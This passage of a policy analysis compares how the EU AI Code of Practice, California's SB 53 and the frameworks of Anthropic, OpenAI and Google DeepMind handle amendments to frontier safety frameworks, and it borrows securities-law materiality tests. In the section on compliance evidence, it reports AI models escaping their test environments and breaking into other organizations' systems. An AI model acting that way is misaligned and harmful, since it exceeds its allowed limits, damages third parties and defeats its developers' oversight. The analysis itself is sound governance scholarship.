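The assessment has two parts. For adequacy, the company considers whether its processes suit the risks from its models, now and over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists every departure from the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons, and plans how to prevent more. If the framework needs to change, the company must update it "without undue delay" and include a changelog, as with any other update. But Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates, so it doesn't require the company to send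 the AI Office an assessment that leads to no changes.

A company can misjudge materiality under the Code too. If it wrongly decides that an incident was minor, it may put off a reassessment until the yearly deadline. But it must still log every edit to its framework, whether or not it considers the edit material.

An edit could also occasionally trigger a reassessment. The higher biology threshold might itself materially undermine the framework's adequacy, and the words "will be" would cover an edit that the company has only planned. This will rarely matter in practice, because a company that has just approved a new threshold presumably considers it adequate.

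The Code has similar rules for Model Reports, in which signatories justify the risk from each model. A signatory must update a report when something materially undermines that justification, and every updated report includes a changelog. These rules do not use the AI Act's term "substantial modification", which concerns changes to AI systems.

### What the public sees

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of their framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Signatories can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A signatory doesn't have to publish a summary if all its models count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets the Code's conditions.

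The measure sets no deadline and doesn't mention the changelog. A signatory could replace last year's summary with a new one and leave readers to work out what had changed and why. CSET's criticism of the limited disclosure applies especially to revisions, because a summary may leave out the sentence the company edited.

California's publication duties fill some of this gap, but only for the developers they cover. If a European developer is below California's revenue threshold, the public would get at most the summary.

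### Advantages and costs of logging everything

Logging every update works well for the first two hypothetical edits. The developer can record the spelling correction in one line and note that only the renamed team's name is new. The change would matter more if the team's powers had moved too. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a framework must describe who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about risk.

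The other three edits affect content that the Code regulates directly. A signatory must justify the trigger points for its evaluations, so it needs a reason for moving from a compute trigger to a six-month schedule, although the Code accepts both kinds. It must also justify its risk tiers (the Code's term for capability thresholds and similar levels of risk), including the higher biology threshold. The new domain, harmful manipulation, is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are loss of control, cyberattack, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. A signatory whose framework covered only biology and cyberattack would therefore have fallen short of its commitments before the edit.

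The Code also sets a minimum standard, which California's act doesn't. Signatories must keep their framework "at least state-of-the-art", so a logged and well-explained edit can still be unacceptable if it makes the framework too weak. This protection depends partly on other developers, because if several leading companies dropped the same safeguard, it would be harder to argue that the state of the art included it.

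The main drawback of the design is that the AI Office has to find the important changes itself. The number of documents shouldn't be a serious problem, since ten developers updating their frameworks every month would send the office 120 changelogs a year. Fortune (2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and software can compare two versions in seconds, so a removed safeguard would be hard to hide among corrected typos.

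Judging what a change means is harder. The invented developer could write that the six-month schedule "simplified the timing of evaluations", which would be true but would not show whether the company would now test its models less. The AI Office can demand the missing information about the pace of training, but a member of the public reading the same entry cannot.

Companies could make the sorting easier by putting the changes they consider most important at the top of the changelog. They would again have to judge which changes matter most, but a mistake would do little harm because readers could still see the other changes in the log.

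A complete log of changes to the text can also miss changes in practice, because under the Code, companies need to give only a "high-level description" of their processes. That leaves room for the vague commitments that Stelling and colleagues criticized. A log of changes to one document would not necessarily cover changes to another. Anthropic, for example, has a compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

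### Evidence of compliance so far

There seems to be no public record of how many framework updates the AI Office has received, or whether they included changelogs. Outside checks on frameworks are rare in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to scarce public information and a lack of standardized external audits.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq lists security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of released models as subjects of the safety questions, but not changes to frameworks. The companies replied, and the office was still analyzing their answers in early November,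 according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

On 6 November (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*), the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. It asked, among other things, how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the companies had written those changes into the frameworks they file under the Code, the AI Office should already have had an explanation. The companies may have changed their practices without updating the frameworks, the changelogs may have been too brief, or the office may have wanted one complete account.

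Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own AI agents are doing. Changelogs have the same weakness as incident reports, since the regulator depends on what the company knows and chooses to write. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament call on the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims.

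The Commission's power to act on incidents during testing is also uncertain. By mid-October it had not found a breach or imposed a sanction over the break-ins, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and experts doubt that it covers these cases. A Commission official said the Act could apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Code covers risk throughout a model's development, so signatories may have promised to reassess their frameworks after incidents that the Commission can't penalize.

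## How developers' own frameworks sort their amendments

The state laws leave "material modification" undefined, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't supply a working definition in their own rules for amending their frameworks. OpenAI treats "material updates" separately from other changes but doesn't define them. Anthropic puts every change through the same procedure. Google DeepMind has a rule for when to review its framework but none for sorting the changes that follow.

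### OpenAI's "material updates"

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53. Senior safety, security, legal and compliance staff can propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents "material updates" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for following the EU Code of Practice. It also promises to record the changes and its justifications in a changelog and publish them within 30 days of the update.

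The word "material", the justification and the 30-day deadline all match California's duty, so OpenAI has probably adopted the statutory category without deciding what belongs in it. The clause has no rule for other updates, so neither board has to see them, and OpenAI doesn't promise to log or explain them.

The clause's heading refers to an "approval process", but the text contains no approval step. OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" but doesn't specify whether it does so before they take effect. More people inside and outside the company therefore see an update if it is classed as material, but the classification may not delay it.

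OpenAI uses "material" more carefully for models than for its framework. Where the EU AI Act applies, OpenAI updates a model's safety report if something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the model's risks. It gives three examples: further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI doesn't commit to applying this effect-based test to its framework. If it did, raising the biology threshold would be material, but adding a new risk domain would not.

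In its framework, OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It says much the same about most of its risk tiers for loss of control. These warnings don't make a later change immaterial, because readers who expect a threshold to move still won't know where it moved or why unless OpenAI tells them.

### Anthropic's single procedure

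Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not sort amendments into classes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new version by its effective date and record the differences in a changelog.

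Taken literally, this would require board approval even to correct a typo. In practice, Anthropic bundles small corrections with larger changes. Version 3.4, for example, made five changes and also fixed typos and formatting. Even with board approval required, Anthropic issued versions 3.1 to 3.4 within 134 days of version 3.0, at intervals of 27 to 43 days. A board that acted only at quarterly meetings could not have approved each version on that schedule.

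The publication rule is stricter than California's because a new version can't take effect until the public can read it. Under California's rule, staff might follow one text for up to 30 days while outsiders read another.

Anthropic sorts its changes only when it describes them. In the changelog for version 3.1, it called the revisions "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to one capability threshold. It covered the small edits for style and clarity in a single sentence. Anthropic has posted redlines, which are copies with every change marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, so readers can check its descriptions against them. It posted none for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite, so a redline would probably have been little help.

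The single procedure is also easy to audit. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. A reviewer could look for changes that skipped the board or were left out of the changelog, without judging their importance.

### Google DeepMind's review rule

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies a materiality test to the decision to review the framework. Version 3.1, published on 17 April, commits the company to a review at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". The EU Code uses almost the same wording. After the review, the company "may" update its risk domains, thresholds, tests and mitigations where necessary, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review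 the new version.

In the update section of its framework, Google DeepMind doesn't separate major from minor changes or promise a changelog, reasons or a publication date. It does list what it changed in version 3.1, but gives only dates and links for the three earlier versions. The six listed changes range from a new set of lower thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to a new glossary, and Google DeepMind gives reasons for few of them. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgment.

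Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind is much more precise about changes to models than about changes to its framework. Its glossary defines a "material capability increase" as meaningful new capabilities, or materially better performance, that the company believes could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. One example is a new version that reaches a critical threshold the previous version did not.

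The company could adapt this definition to its framework by treating a change as material if it alters a commitment and could undermine the case that the company's risks are acceptable. Staff could apply this test to a draft, which makes it more useful than an undefined "material". But it would exclude every change that strengthens the framework, and the company would make the judgment because the definition includes the words "we believe".

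### The clauses compared

| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of change | None | "Material updates" and, by implication, all others | None |
| Definition of the class | Not needed | None | Not needed |
| Internal step | Board approves every change | Two board-level bodies see material updates | Governance bodies review the updated version |
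| Promised record | Changelog for every change | Changelog with justifications for material updates | None promised, though version 3.1 has a list of changes |
| Promised publication | On or before the effective date | Changes and justifications within 30 days, for material updates | No date |
| What prompts an update | New knowledge and experience, in general terms | Yearly assessment and a list of factors | Yearly review, or sooner if adequacy or adherence is materially undermined |

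Under Anthropic's clause, all five of the invented developer's edits would go to the board and into the changelog. Under OpenAI's clause, the higher biology threshold would surely count as material, but the spelling correction and the renamed team would not. The legal department would have to decide about the six-month testing schedule and the new risk domain without guidance from the text. Google DeepMind's governance bodies would review all five edits as part of a new version, but the company doesn't promise to tell the public about any of them.

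A framework can also attach a duty to one kind of change. Magic, for example, requires its board to approve any increase in its thresholds. The rule is narrow, but nobody has to interpret "material" to apply it. It works best where it is clear which of two thresholds is higher.

### Do the clauses state what triggers an update?

OpenAI's Governance Framework very likely meets the requirement in California's SB 53 to describe "any criteria that trigger updates". OpenAI will assess the framework at least every 12 months, counting from the dates SB 53 and the EU Code took effect. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so the first assessment under it is due by the start of 2027. OpenAI's legal department also considers factors including changes in law, model capabilities, safeguards and industry practice, and incidents affecting the industry.

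These factors are weak criteria because they prompt an assessment but not necessarily an update, and because "such as" leaves the list open. A new jailbreak technique (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) might count as a change in "related technologies", but OpenAI doesn't commit to responding within a given time. The statute doesn't require more, because it sets no minimum.

Google DeepMind's framework has one firm trigger, which leads only to a review. If this is the company's California framework, the clause is probably enough, for the same reason. The overview and the update section leave that unclear, because neither identifies the document as the California framework the way OpenAI's introduction does.

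Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the vaguest of the three on this point. Anthropic says it will "continually update" the policy as it learns more about capabilities and risks, improves its safety measures and gains experience in an industry with many developers. That would be a weak answer to SB 53's requirement, but the requirement applies to a different document, Anthropic's statutory framework. In version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, Anthropic committed to re-evaluating its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards. That criterion is firmer because an outsider who sees the upgrade can ask for the re-evaluation.

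### Letting developers define "material"

A developer that sorts its own changes decides in practice which ones are material, at least until an attorney general challenges the decision. The main argument for allowing this is that the developer knows the framework best. Outsiders may not know, for example, which of two similar sentences staff rely on when deciding whether to release a model.

Anthropic's early experience supports this argument. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in one of its evaluations without amending its policy, although the policy's ambiguous wording could be read as requiring an amendment. It believed the new evaluation was better. The revised policy no longer specified evaluations in advance, and Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. An outsider drafting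 a general definition might well have counted every change of test as material, which would have given developers a reason to keep using outdated tests.

A written definition would also be enforceable. If a developer promises in its Californian framework to publish every change to a threshold, breaking the promise could violate the law even if a court would not have considered the change material. Employees and auditors could also check the company's work against that promise.

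A company also has a reason to leave "material" undefined. A broad definition creates legal obligations, and a narrow one invites criticism. Leaving the term undefined avoids both and lets the legal department decide each case once it knows how embarrassing a public justification would be. Publishing one means admitting that something important changed, often just before a release.

Anthropic's labels show that a company can describe its own changes generously. Its update page called version 2.1 "minor updates", although that version added a capability threshold for weapons development. It also used "minor" for version 2.2, which excluded more kinds of insider from the threats a security standard covers. Both labels may be defensible because each revision was short, but a reader worried about theft by employees would hardly consider version 2.2 minor.

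The labels did little harm, because Anthropic published both versions and described what had changed. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the same label could have kept the change out of the changelog. This is the strongest reason to separate how a developer labels a change from whether it logs it. A developer can reasonably say which changes it considers most important, as long as it logs the others too. GovAI observes that the risk reports and safety roadmaps Anthropic introduced in version 3.0 still rely largely on self-reporting. Readers must also take the developer's word that a change is "minor" unless they can see the edit.

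A court doesn't have to accept a developer's definition of a material change. If OpenAI counted only weakened safeguards as material, the Attorney General could still argue that California's duty covers adding a new risk domain. A published definition couldn't narrow the statute, though it might help the company show that it had acted consistently.

### A statutory framework beside a voluntary policy

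Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such a plan. The framework covers risks from cyberattacks, AI sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also describes Anthropic's capability tiers and how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

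*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that Anthropic uses the new framework to meet its legal duties and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary statement of best practice. Anthropic says much of the compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, including those in the policy.

Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its policy that the policy may address some regulatory requirements but isn't meant to cover them all, and that separate documents will deal with the rest. It explains in a footnote that "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning in the policy, which includes existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, and that separate compliance frameworks deal with statutory definitions like California's.

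A change to the policy therefore doesn't normally change the statutory framework. Anthropic replaced the entire policy on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the 30-day duty would have applied only if it had also materially changed the compliance framework. Anthropic published its reasons for the rewrite anyway.

Anthropic has the better argument that the policy is not part of its statutory framework. An attorney general could argue that it is, whatever Anthropic calls it, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk and the policy contains such protocols. But the act requires a developer to write and publish "a" framework, and if every internal document on catastrophic risk belonged to it, the company would have to publish all of them. Companies would also have less reason to promise more than the law requires, since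 each extra promise would become enforceable.

The separation is harder to maintain when both documents cover the same practice. Suppose the invented developer states its biology threshold in both a statutory framework and a voluntary policy, but raises the threshold only in the policy. The old threshold still binds the developer in California. If it releases a model without the safeguards that the statutory framework requires, it has violated that framework, even if it announced the new policy openly. To use the higher threshold, it must also amend the statutory framework, and that amendment would be material.

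A company can delete a commitment that appears only in its voluntary policy without triggering the 30-day duty, although the ban on misleading statements still applies to what it tells the public. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 ensures that developers can't quietly abandon the transparency practices the law makes mandatory. More specific promises have this protection only if the developer repeats them in its statutory framework.

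OpenAI has had the same arrangement since May 2026, but ties its two documents more closely. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the Governance Framework as applying the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The Governance Framework's introduction states that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices". It also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company governs deployment.

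That reference matters because SB 53 requires a framework to address internal governance practices. The Governance Framework mentions recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group but doesn't identify who makes the final decision to release a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership decides and the board can reverse its decision. If OpenAI gave someone else the final decision by editing only the Preparedness Framework, it could claim that its statutory framework was unchanged. The Attorney General could reply that OpenAI had put part of the required description in the Preparedness Framework, so editing it also modified the statutory framework. That reply seems right when the detail missing from the Governance Framework is as basic as who decides on a release.

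The Governance Framework's second and third tiers for biological and chemical risk also closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. If OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, announced in August 2026, changes those levels, the Governance Framework's tiers will stay the same until OpenAI edits them too.

OpenAI has promised to make such edits in the Governance Framework's section on changes, where it commits to keeping the document up to date with its policies and procedures under the California law and the EU Code. The promise covers changes in OpenAI's practice as well as changes to the Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new requirements such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. If these requirements apply to models under the Governance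 Framework, OpenAI should describe them there. But the promise has no deadline, and the 30 days for publishing a material update start only once OpenAI has made the update.

For California, OpenAI's Governance Framework is the framework itself, but for the EU it is only the public summary of a separate document, the Safety and Security Framework. The Code requires OpenAI to log every update to the full version, which it gives the AI Office. OpenAI could therefore have to log a change and explain it to the AI Office even though the text that binds it in California stays the same.

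## The securities-law test of what a reasonable investor would consider important

American courts have spent decades interpreting "material" in securities law, which governs what companies must tell investors. They treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Safety frameworks also have readers who aren't investors, so anyone who borrows the test has to decide whose judgment counts. That choice determines whether some of the invented developer's edits are material.

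### The Supreme Court's definition

The definition comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.*, a 1976 U.S. Supreme Court decision about a shareholder vote. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, National Industries had bought 34% of TSC's voting shares from its founder, and National's nominees held five of the ten seats on TSC's board. The board then recommended selling TSC's assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document sent to shareholders before the vote left out facts about National's influence and an investment bank's less favorable view of the deal.

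The appeals court had counted as material "all facts which a reasonable shareholder might consider important". The U.S. Supreme Court replaced this with a stricter test, under which there must be a "substantial likelihood" that the missing fact would have seemed important to a reasonable shareholder choosing how to vote. The fact must carry real weight in the decision or, as the Court also put it, significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it doesn't have to change anyone's vote.

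One of the omitted facts, that National's president also chaired TSC's board, shows how the total mix works. Shareholders could already read about National's 34% stake, its five nominees and the jobs those nominees held at National, so the Court refused to rule, without a trial, that the missing title was material. Similarly, readers would learn little from the invented developer's move to a six-month testing schedule if they already knew how fast the company trains its models and when it had run past tests. Without that information, the edit raises a serious question about whether testing has become less frequent.

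The Court worried that if managers could be liable for leaving out anything a shareholder might care about, they would protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information", which would make disclosures useless. This is less of a danger for frameworks. Few developers publish one, and the four amended versions that Anthropic issued in 134 days did not overwhelm readers. A legislature could reasonably use "might" for a duty to publish and explain a change, and keep "would" for a duty to get the board's approval, where unnecessary work is a greater burden.

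### Probability and magnitude

Investors often care about events that may never happen. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering. *The Two Faces of Materiality* (2013), a law article, recounts that Basic's share price rose when the truth came out. Shareholders who had sold at the lower price sued.

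The Court held that the materiality of merger talks depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company, rejecting Basic's argument that such talks were too uncertain to be material. A court judges the likelihood by looking for signs that the company is serious. The opinion's examples, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1988), include "board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations between principals". According to a summary by Casebriefs, no single event short of closing the deal is necessary or sufficient to make the talks material.

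The news that Basic denied was good, but it was as material as bad news would have been. A reader-based test for frameworks would therefore cover changes that strengthen protection as well as changes that weaken it. This fits the broad reading of California's law.

The same weighing can be tried on the invented developer's higher biology threshold. Suppose the edit raises the chance of a $1 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. Property damage counts as catastrophic under SB 53 only above $1 billion, so this is about the smallest catastrophe of its kind. The expected cost is the added probability multiplied by the loss:

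0.001 × $1,000,000,000 = $1,000,000

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the 0.1 points apply to each model, and the developer releases ten models under the new threshold, the expected cost is about $10 million. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the expected cost is $100 million for a single model. The calculation leaves out deaths.

Nobody can yet estimate the added probability well, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. An analyst would have to multiply guesses. There might be a 20% chance that the developer releases a model that falls between the old and new thresholds, a 10% chance that a capable group then tries to make a weapon with it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds only because the old safeguards are missing. The product is 0.1%. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the expected cost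 could be anywhere from about $37,000 to $27 million.

Developers can't be sure what their own models can do. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warned that it may not correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes another warning from the filing, that some capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Without knowing what its model can do, a developer can't say precisely how much risk a new threshold adds.

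*Basic* is still useful without a number, because the Court's examples are things a company does and records. For a framework, the equivalents an auditor could look for would be a model in training that will probably fall between the old and new thresholds, a written objection from the safety team, or a request for the edit from the people planning a release. If the safety team had warned that the next model would need filters under version 1.0 but not under the new text, the edit would clearly be important, whatever the exact probability of an attack.

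### Why a single number can't settle the question

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a company's argument that reports of harm from its product could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales. Investors alleged that the company had kept quiet about reports from medical professionals that patients had lost their sense of smell after using it. The Court reasoned that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, and that investors may reasonably do so too. But it also said that such reports aren't material merely because they exist, and that their source, content and context must be considered.

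Evidence about AI safeguards often falls short of statistical significance. Suppose the invented developer removes a misuse filter after testers have bypassed it a handful of times. Those cases are too few to calculate a failure rate, and nobody could show that the removal had a statistically significant effect on the risk of a catastrophe. Under the reasoning in *Matrixx*, the company could not treat the removal as immaterial for that reason alone.

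As a rule of thumb, many companies and auditors treated an error in the accounts as immaterial if it was less than 5% of the relevant item, such as net income. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, published in 1999, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted 5% as a starting point for the analysis but wrote that relying only on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

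The bulletin lists qualitative factors that can make a small error material, such as whether it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, affects compliance with a regulation or a loan agreement, raises managers' pay, or conceals an unlawful transaction. Another factor is whether the figure could have been measured precisely or was always an estimate. The staff also warned that errors too small to matter individually can be material together. Small changes to a safety framework can add up in the same way.

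Some of these factors have close equivalents in a framework. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model scores 50% on a biology test, and it raises the threshold to 52%. The change is small, but if its newest model scored 51%, the developer no longer has to add safeguards for that model, much as a small accounting error can turn a loss into a profit. An edit made so that managers can meet a release date on which their bonuses depend resembles an accounting error that raises their pay. These signs are much easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe, although outsiders would need the test score or the bonus terms.

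### Who is the reasonable reader?

The shareholder in *TSC* was deciding how to vote, whereas people read a framework for several purposes. The table shows how five kinds of reader would see the invented developer's three substantive edits.

| Reader and decision | Six-month testing schedule | Higher biology threshold | New domain, harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator: whether to investigate | Important, because it changes what counts as a missed test | Important | Important if the law covers the domain |
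| Member of the public: whether to trust the company or press for stricter rules | Depends on the pace of training | Important | Probably important |
| Employee on the safety team: whether to object or leave | Important | Important | Important, because the team gets no new staff |
| Business customer: whether to build on the model | Rarely important | Important if others could misuse its product | Important in advertising or politics, less so elsewhere |
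| Investor: whether to buy, hold or sell | Important if it speeds up or delays releases | Important if it brings a release forward or adds serious liability | Important if it adds much cost or limits what the company can sell |

All five readers could care about the higher biology threshold, but for different reasons. An investor might welcome it because the company can now sell a capable model without paying for stronger safeguards. A member of the public might object to the model being sold without those safeguards. The choice of reader matters most for the testing schedule and the new domain.

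A regulator would be a poor reference point for a notice law because an enforcer has reason to care about even a harmless rewording, so nearly any edit to a commitment would count as material. Employees would be a poor choice too, because they could recognize things that most readers of the published text could not, such as that a renamed team has the same staff and powers, or that a dull sentence about "review" is the one that stops releases. A customer cares mainly about its own product and may have no interest in rules for models that the developer uses only internally.

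For California's duty, the reasonable reader should be an informed outsider who understands thresholds and evaluations but lacks the company's internal knowledge. This reader uses the framework to judge how well the developer manages catastrophic risk. The Legislature wanted to give the public timely and accurate information. Few members of the public could say how much harder it is to help an expert than a novice make a weapon, but researchers and journalists can, and many other people rely on their accounts.

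For this reader, the higher threshold is material. So is the new testing schedule, because until the company explains the change, the reader can't tell whether it will test more or less. The new domain is material to the extent that the law covers it.

Defining the reader this way brings the test close to the broad reading of SB 53, under which any changed commitment on the ten statutory subjects is material. But the informed outsider could still dismiss a change on a listed subject as trivial. For example, if the invented developer moved its yearly internal training session from May to June, that would change a governance practice, but few readers would want a justification.

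### When the reader really is an investor

Several frontier developers already have public shareholders. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It then delayed its plans, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027 (The Standard, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026).

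Anthropic's filing has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation. It also says it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. These warnings cover what could go wrong, but the rule for amending Anthropic's framework is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the board approves every change.

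The warnings also show that safety information written for investors tends to focus on harm to the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. This is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which acknowledges "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. But the passages quoted in the press repeatedly refer to harm to "our business", because risk factors are meant to describe that kind of harm. A framework change that made a catastrophe slightly more likely without affecting the company's finances would not naturally be listed among them.

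Listing doesn't oblige Anthropic to tell shareholders about every material change to its policy, because American securities law has no general duty to disclose everything material. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence violates the part of the main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Companies must also report particular events on Form 8-K, which has no item for safety frameworks, and disclose material changes to their risk factors in periodic reports.

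A change to a safety framework would therefore matter under the investor test mainly because of what the company had said elsewhere. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If Anthropic had then been planning to release models before finishing their safety tests, shareholders could argue that the promise was misleading. The company would probably reply that the promise was too general to rely on and that investors also had the filing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own and expects the whole industry to do it together. This doesn't contradict Amodei's promise,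 since a company can check its own systems carefully without slowing the wider race. But a reasonable investor would read both the promise and the filing before deciding what a change to the framework meant.

Anthropic's ownership also leaves its public shareholders with only one practical decision that securities law protects, which is whether to keep their shares. A company controlled by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote, and the Long Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal notes that public holders can't outvote either. *TSC* concerned facts that are important in deciding how to vote, but a public shareholder who dislikes a new threshold at Anthropic can't realistically vote it down.

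Anthropic's shareholders have an unusual reason to care about its Responsible Scaling Policy. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The policy is some of the best evidence of how the company strikes that balance. Investors would want to know about a major change to it, whether they expect the company to give up some profit for safety or hope it won't.

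### What carries over to frameworks

The most useful parts of the investor test are that materiality depends on context and that no single number settles it. A court that took the same approach to safety frameworks could find a two-point change in a threshold material because of the model that the change allows to pass. The test's standard of proof is also sensible, because nobody has to show that the investor would have acted differently.

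Investors mostly share the aim of making money. They disagree about how risky a company is or how long to wait for a return, but a judge can usually assume that they would all want to know about a large loss. Readers of a safety framework have more varied aims. A customer who wants fewer refused requests and a biosecurity researcher who wants stronger filters can both be reasonable, yet they would rank the same edits differently. Specifying that the informed outsider's purpose is to judge how well the developer manages catastrophic risk removes much of this disagreement.

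The securities-law test can also draw on share prices, an advantage that frameworks mostly lack. If a company's shares fall sharply when it reveals a fact, that is good evidence that investors thought the fact important. But share prices provide very little information about safety. At the offering price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on its outstanding shares, according to The Tech Portal. Even if shareholders bore the whole $1 million expected cost of the hypothetical threshold change, the share price would fall by less than a hundredth of a cent, or by about a fifth of a cent at the high estimate of $27 million. The price rose by more than 34% on the first day of trading, so no analyst could detect such a small change. The price might even rise if investors thought a looser threshold would bring products to market sooner.

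The investor test would also be more lenient toward larger companies. Under *Basic*, a court compares the size of a possible event with the company's activity as a whole. An expected cost of $27 million is 5.4% of annual revenue for a developer just above SB 53's $500 million line, but less than 0.1% of the $33.24 billion Anthropic took in over the first nine months of 2026, even though the danger to the public is the same. A framework law should measure a change against the protection the framework provides, regardless of the developer's revenue.

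In securities law, a fact that investors already know doesn't alter the total mix of information, so a company usually isn't liable for failing to repeat it. If California copied that rule, the invented developer's chief executive could mention the higher biology threshold in a podcast interview, and the company could then argue that the edit contained nothing new and needed no justification. California should instead compare the new text with the baseline. The company's other statements can help readers understand the edit, but they shouldn't excuse the company from publishing and explaining it.

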